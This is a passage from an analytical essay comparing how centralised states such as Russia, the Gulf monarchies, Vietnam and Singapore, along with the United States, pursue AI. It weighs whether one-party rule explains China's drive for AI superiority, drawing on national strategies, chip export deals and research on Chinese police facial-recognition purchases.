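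Private companies matter in a similar way. He and Heeks discuss them mainly as promoters of the cold war story, but companies also build the technology. The Soviet government owned its missile factories and could decide how many missiles to make, whereas Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own investors and plans. An agreement between governments would have to bind companies that might otherwise keep racing each other.

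Even people who accept the comparison disagree about what to do. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg use the same rivalry to argue that arms control would be a disaster. Both positions can find support in the Soviet record, because Moscow largely kept the 1963 test ban but broke the biological weapons convention from the start. The test ban covered explosions that other countries could detect from a distance, while the convention covered work inside closed laboratories.

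## What do comparisons with Russia, the Gulf monarchies and other centralised states show?

Many people expect China to seek superiority in AI because one party governs it with few checks. The idea has some logic, since a leadership that controls the budget, the police and the largest companies can spend heavily on a technology without much argument and use AI to watch its own citizens. But if centralised rule itself produced the drive for superiority, other centralised states should show it too, and democracies should show less of it.

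The label "centralised" fits some of the countries usually compared with China better than others. Vietnam is the most similar to China, with a ruling Communist Party, a Politburo and five-year plans. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, is also prime minister and chairs the state AI company. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, but Abu Dhabi has most of the oil and makes most of the decisions about AI. Russia holds elections, but Vladimir Putin does not risk losing them. The label fits Singapore least well. The People's Action Party has governed there since 1959 and plans the economy closely, but it faces real opponents, who won 10 of the 97 elected seats in 2025.

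| Country | Stated aim | Money and chips | Reliance on foreign partners | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | World-leading AI by 2030 | About $139 billion of infrastructure spending forecast for 2026; growing supply of domestic chips | Still wants some Nvidia chips, but trains its own models | Industry, consumer services, government and policing |
| Russia | Leading positions in AI, with Russian-made models | One exaflop of supercomputing by 2030 | Chips through third countries; Chinese open models | War in Ukraine, banking, internet search |
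| UAE | One of the leading AI nations by 2031 | Five-gigawatt data-centre campus planned; US approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips | American chips, cloud companies and export licences | Government services; computing for foreign customers |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 | 1.9 gigawatts of data centres planned by 2030; the same US approval | American chips, investors and export licences | Arabic-language services, the oil industry, rented computing |
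| Singapore | "AI for the public good" | Over S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030 | American chips and cloud services; American and Chinese open models | Finance, health care, manufacturing, public services |
| Vietnam | Top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030 | At least 3% of the state budget for science, innovation and digital technology | Nvidia chips and joint projects | Software services, manufacturing, public administration |

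China is the only country in the table whose aims could plausibly include overtaking the United States. Vietnam, whose political system is most like China's, aims to rank third in its own region. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, when China was still researching one, and the law took effect in March 2026.

Size explains much of this. In 2024 China's economy was almost forty times as large as Vietnam's and more than eight times as large as Russia's. Even if Vietnam's leaders wanted to dominate the world through AI, they would have no reason to put that in a plan. Their modest target is good evidence that one-party rule does not always lead to a race, but it is not evidence of what the same party would want if it governed 1.4 billion people.

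Other centralised governments are mostly interested in AI as a tool of administration. Kazakhstan has a ministry of artificial intelligence, and its minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, argues that AI will matter most in public administration, because governments have scale, a public mandate and control over critical data. Abu Dhabi has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. These governments want officials to work faster and perhaps to know more about citizens, and they can do both with models developed in other countries.

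### Russia after Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China published its national AI plan, Putin told students in Yaroslavl that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He then said that he would not want anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia led it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. He announced no programme or funding. Analysts have quoted the first remark ever since, often next to China's plan, as proof that autocrats see AI as a route to domination, but they less often quote the rest. Putin may have been describing an ambition, or a fear of what America would do with a lead.

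Russia produced a national AI strategy in October 2019 with help from Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Its aims included leading positions for Russia in AI worldwide and research towards "universal (strong)" AI, a less ambiguous term for AGI than the Chinese *tongyong*. Anyone judging countries by their official texts would have had to rank Russia among the most determined racers.

Putin approved a revised strategy in February 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and two years of heavy sanctions. It listed a shortage of computing power among Russia's problems and set measurable targets.

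| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing capacity | 0.073 exaflops | At least 1 exaflop |
| Annual sales of services to develop and install AI | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles |
| New AI graduates a year | About 3,000 | At least 15,500 |

An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, or a billion billion calculations per second. The 2022 figure almost equals the combined score of the seven Russian machines on that year's Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. If the strategy uses the same measure, Russia hopes to have about as much computing power in the whole country by 2030 as a single American machine, Frontier, had in 2022. The sales target comes to roughly $700 million a year. Alibaba spends about ten times that on chips, buildings and other assets in one quarter.

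The ranking leaves out computers that their owners do not submit, so the true figure was probably higher. Sanctions cannot explain all of the weakness, because Russian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips without much difficulty until early 2022. Yandex, the country's main search company, built its largest machine in that period, using about 1,600 of those chips. Four and a half years after Putin's remark, no Russian company or ministry had bought chips on the scale of the leading American or Chinese companies.

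The invasion of Ukraine worsened Russia's position. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, and the digital ministry estimated that about 100,000 computer specialists left the country in 2022 and stayed abroad. Some chips still arrived through intermediaries, so they do not appear in official sales figures. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers in a few months. Servers of that type normally hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments may have contained nearly 9,000 chips, several times as many as Yandex's largest machine.

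Russia has its own AI models. Sberbank trains the GigaChat series, and in November 2025 it released a version with 702 billion parameters that anyone can download. But Yandex started training one of its main 2025 models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and T-Bank, another large Russian bank, has also built models on Qwen. Putin told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Eleven months later, in November 2025, he warned against critical dependence on foreign AI and ordered officials to set up a task force. A 2024 index by the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI.

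Putin's remark was at least as grand as anything in the Chinese plan. Yet nine years later, China's best models trail America's by months, and Russian companies adapt Chinese ones. China had large internet companies, many more engineers than Russia, and investors willing to pay for them. These resources were a better guide to what each country would achieve than its leader's statements.

Putin may still have wanted to lead, since a state can race as fast as it is able to and still be slow. A country with a weak AI industry can also use AI to do harm. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find targets by itself using a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. Russia did not need a frontier model for that, and a treaty on frontier models would not have prevented it.

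### Ambition on American chips

The rulers of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have the money Russia lacks, but they have spent it in a way that makes them depend on the United States.

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. Few arrangements are more centralised. For years G42 bought equipment from both the United States and China. In October 2023 Washington extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to most of the Middle East, which gave G42 a reason to choose between them. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

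During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI and other American companies plan to use one gigawatt of it. Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, Humain, the same week and ordered Nvidia chips. Humain's chief executive has said he wants it to be the world's third-largest AI provider, after America and China.

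The US Commerce Department did not authorise the Gulf companies G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each until November 2025, and it made the purchases conditional on security and reporting requirements. If the chips arrived, each company would have far more computing power than DeepSeek's founder told investors his company had.

Neither has produced a model to match DeepSeek's. The UAE came closest in 2023, when a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, which was for a time among the best open models in the world. K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in September 2025, is built on an older Qwen model. A government needs more than chips to build a leading model, and the Gulf states have fewer experienced researchers than either superpower. They also plan to rent much of their new computing power to American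 companies, which suggests a commercial aim more than a race for superiority.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on who controls AI systems, Tran (2026) warns that a model hosted at home can still depend on foreign chips, software tools and updates. A government may own the data centre and have full legal authority over it, yet still have to rewrite its applications, move its data and retrain its staff to change supplier. Gulf rulers have knowingly accepted this kind of dependence. If Washington refused the next export licence, which it could do, they would have few other places to buy chips of the same quality.

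The Gulf monarchies' choice counts against the theory that autocrats need to dominate AI. Their rulers have few checks on their power, enormous wealth and a stated wish to be among the leaders, yet they have settled for a place in someone else's supply chain. They have also accepted foreign conditions on how they use the chips, so a centralised government can agree to outside monitoring when the reward is large enough.

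China's position is different, however, because relying on American chips would mean depending on the country it is most likely to fight. The Gulf monarchies already rely on the United States for their defence, so relying on it for chips adds little to the risk. The United States also offers the Gulf states its best chips but refuses to sell them to China. If it made China the same offer, China's response would be better evidence of its preferences than the Gulf example is.

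### Do national strategies differ by regime?

Many researchers have compared national AI strategies, but few have asked this question directly. These comparisons suggest that nearly all governments use the language of competition.

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied the reasoning in 14 official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany rather than counting words or policies. They found much the same underlying argument in all four countries: AI is an unstoppable revolution, international competition makes it necessary, and the future is uncertain enough to need strong leaders. The wording in democracies could be harsh. The German government warned in its high-technology strategy that "the fast beat the slow", and the Pentagon wrote that failing to adopt AI would leave America with systems "irrelevant to the defense of our people".

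The countries wanted AI for different purposes. German officials wrote about manufacturing and ethics, French officials about serving humanity, and the Trump administration about workers and free markets. China's 2017 plan included forecasting threats to public security and tracking changes in group psychology, and its drafters expected AI to play an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. These purposes reflect regime type more clearly than the talk of a race does. But because their sample included only one autocracy, Bareis and Katzenbach could not tell whether a difference came from autocracy or from something else about China.

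In a larger study, Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime (2023) examined 31 national strategies from 2017 to 2021. They noted by hand which of 13 functions each government took on, such as funding research or writing rules. They then used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. They averaged the two results to sort countries by the role the state gave itself, and the resulting groups included different types of regime.

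| Main role of the state | Countries include | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Development | China, Russia, Japan, South Korea | Choosing a direction for AI and leading others along it |
| Control | Most of the EU members studied, Norway, Mexico | Setting rules and limiting risks |
| Promotion | United States, Britain, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia | Supporting companies and training people |

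China and Russia are in the same group as Japan, South Korea and several European countries from the former Soviet bloc, while Saudi Arabia is in a group with the United States and Britain. A strong state role in technology seems to be linked to East Asia and the former Soviet bloc at least as much as to authoritarian rule.

A serious weakness of the categories for this purpose is that "control" covers ethics, regulation, data and national security, so a law protecting people from surveillance and a programme to expand it could count towards the same role. Both studies are also best read as historical evidence. The strategies predate ChatGPT and the chip controls, and Saudi Arabia's place among the governments with an indirect role looks out of date because it had no Humain in 2021.

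Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, extend the comparison to 2025. They searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories, found that 95 had one, and coded the 74 documents they could get in English, including some updated versions.

| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
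| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Four fifths of the documents include the aim of becoming an AI leader. Ireland wants to lead, and Kenya wants to be Africa's main centre for AI. The goal of a "world-leading level" by 2030 in a Chinese plan is therefore weak evidence of unusual ambition, since most governments that write such plans set a similar goal. However, the four fifths include plans to lead Africa as well as plans to lead the world, and only the latter would concern the US military.

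The low number for national security may also be misleading. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that some governments may cover the subject in separate security strategies, as Canada does in its defence industrial strategy, and their study did not count such documents. It also did not divide the countries by regime type. Doing so with the same data would test the theory more directly than anything now available.

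### Facial recognition and the fear of unrest

Autocrats have a much stronger motive than democratic leaders to want AI that helps them stay in power without winning elections. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines three sets of Chinese records: 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from news reports; nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019; and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered with the industry ministry.

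Local police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. Facial recognition purchases rose only slightly just before an episode and much more in the following quarter. Forces that had acquired more of the technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so they appear to have used what they bought. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang signed a contract for a system covering at least 30 million people.

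Unrest and police spending might both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the unrest that weather predicted, because rain or heat affects whether people gather in the streets but has no obvious effect on the police's need for software. The results were similar.

Beraja and colleagues used the same method to test whether the technology worked. Weather that normally led to protests had less effect in places where the police had already acquired more AI. Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals made no such difference. This supports the view that the police systems discouraged protest, although officials with better surveillance might also have become better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues checked their unrest figures against Radio Free Asia's and found similar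 levels, which makes that second explanation less likely.

The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Police contracts had larger effects than contracts with other public bodies in the same places. One likely reason is that the police gave suppliers access to large amounts of data, which they could reuse to develop other products.

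Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of the Party's stability, or that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation. They cannot observe officials' motives directly, so they call a contract politically motivated if it followed a quarter of above-median unrest. Most of the new products they count are small inventions. State buyers can stimulate innovation in democracies too, as the American military's research agency did with the internet.

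The study is strong evidence that regime security drives one part of Chinese AI policy. This part is unconditional in the first sense, because police who buy cameras after a protest would do so whether or not an American laboratory paused its training runs. But they don't need better cameras than the Americans have. Facial recognition also uses far less computing power than a frontier language model, so this demand could grow for years without producing a race to AGI.

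Regime security gives Beijing reasons both to promote AI and to hold it back, depending on what the system does. Cameras help the police watch the public, but language models may give the Party a reason for restraint, because a chatbot might expose millions of people to content the Party would rather they did not see. The cyberspace regulator therefore checks chatbots before release.

### The United States as the control case

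The United States has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, and its government has declared a race for AI dominance more openly than China's has. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His first administration had issued an order on maintaining American leadership in AI six years earlier. Bareis and Katzenbach found that the Biden administration continued this theme, tying the country's prosperity to its "technological leadership".

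A state therefore does not need to be centralised to want superiority in AI. South Korea, another democracy, is more ambitious than most of the autocracies in the table. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

America's reaction to Japan in the 1980s suggests that it is not only responding to China now, and that it would not relax if its rival were a democracy. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, but many Americans still feared that its carmakers and electronics companies would overtake their own. Their fears led to trade restrictions and, at worst, violence against Asian Americans.

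Power explains the pattern better than regime type does. The United States and China, the two countries that speak of leading the world, have the two largest economies and the most AI companies, and each treats the other as its main competitor. But this explanation rests on only two cases, and it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of racer.

Regime type probably matters more for how a country races than for whether it does. American companies raise money from investors and fight regulation in public, and Congress can refuse what the president wants, as it did in 2025 with the proposed ban on state AI laws. In China, officials can discourage a purchase of foreign chips with a few phone calls. China might therefore be able to order a slowdown more quickly, but outsiders would find an American one easier to verify.

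### Where the comparisons fail

The main weakness of these comparisons is the small number of cases. Of the six countries in the table, only China is large enough to challenge the United States. If China differs from the other five, the cause could be its size, its wealth, its rivalry with Washington, its history or something about Xi himself. Six countries are too few to separate these explanations.

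The cases also influence one another. Yandex, an Abu Dhabi university and Singapore's national AI programme have all built models on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Gulf states wait for decisions in Washington. These countries' aims are modest partly because of what the United States and China have already done. A small country that can download a good Chinese model has less reason to spend billions on building its own, whatever its system of government.

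Analysts often choose countries in a way that predetermines their conclusions. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) selects its countries from the top ten in rankings of AI capacity. This sample is useful for learning from successful countries, but it cannot show whether ambition leads to success, because it probably excludes countries like Russia, which has grand aims and poor results. Political writers also choose cases selectively, but less openly. Those who think China wants to dominate compare it with the Soviet Union and quote Putin, but rarely mention Vietnam. Singapore would suit the argument that China wants only growth, but its leaders, unlike China's, have no reason to fear an American chip embargo.

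Secrecy makes the choice of cases harder to correct. Tran relies mainly on works in English and finds that they cover Chinese finance and implementation unevenly. He treats missing evidence about a country's abilities as an open question, not as a sign that it lacks them. The same caution applies to Russian military computing and to the number of American chips now running in the Gulf, where announcements describe plans and permissions rather than chips in operation.

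The last fault is what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as the analyst does. An American who believes that AGI will decide who rules the world may assume that Xi believes this too and is hiding a programme to build it. An economist who sees AI as an ordinary technology may likewise assume that Chinese planners want only productivity. Regarding the Chinese as fundamentally unlike Americans is just as misleading. People who do so can dismiss any sign of caution in Beijing as a trick, and then no evidence could change their minds.

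A better comparison would follow one country before and after a change of regime, because its size and much of its culture would stay the same. Taiwan and South Korea are the closest examples. Taiwan's government helped to found the chipmaker TSMC in February 1987, five months before it lifted martial law. South Korea's military rulers promoted electronics, and the elected governments that followed them continued to support chipmaking. Both countries still wanted to lead in an important technology after their dictatorships ended. Neither could ever have sought superiority over the United States, so these cases cannot show what a democratic China would do, but they give little reason to think that it would lose interest in AI.
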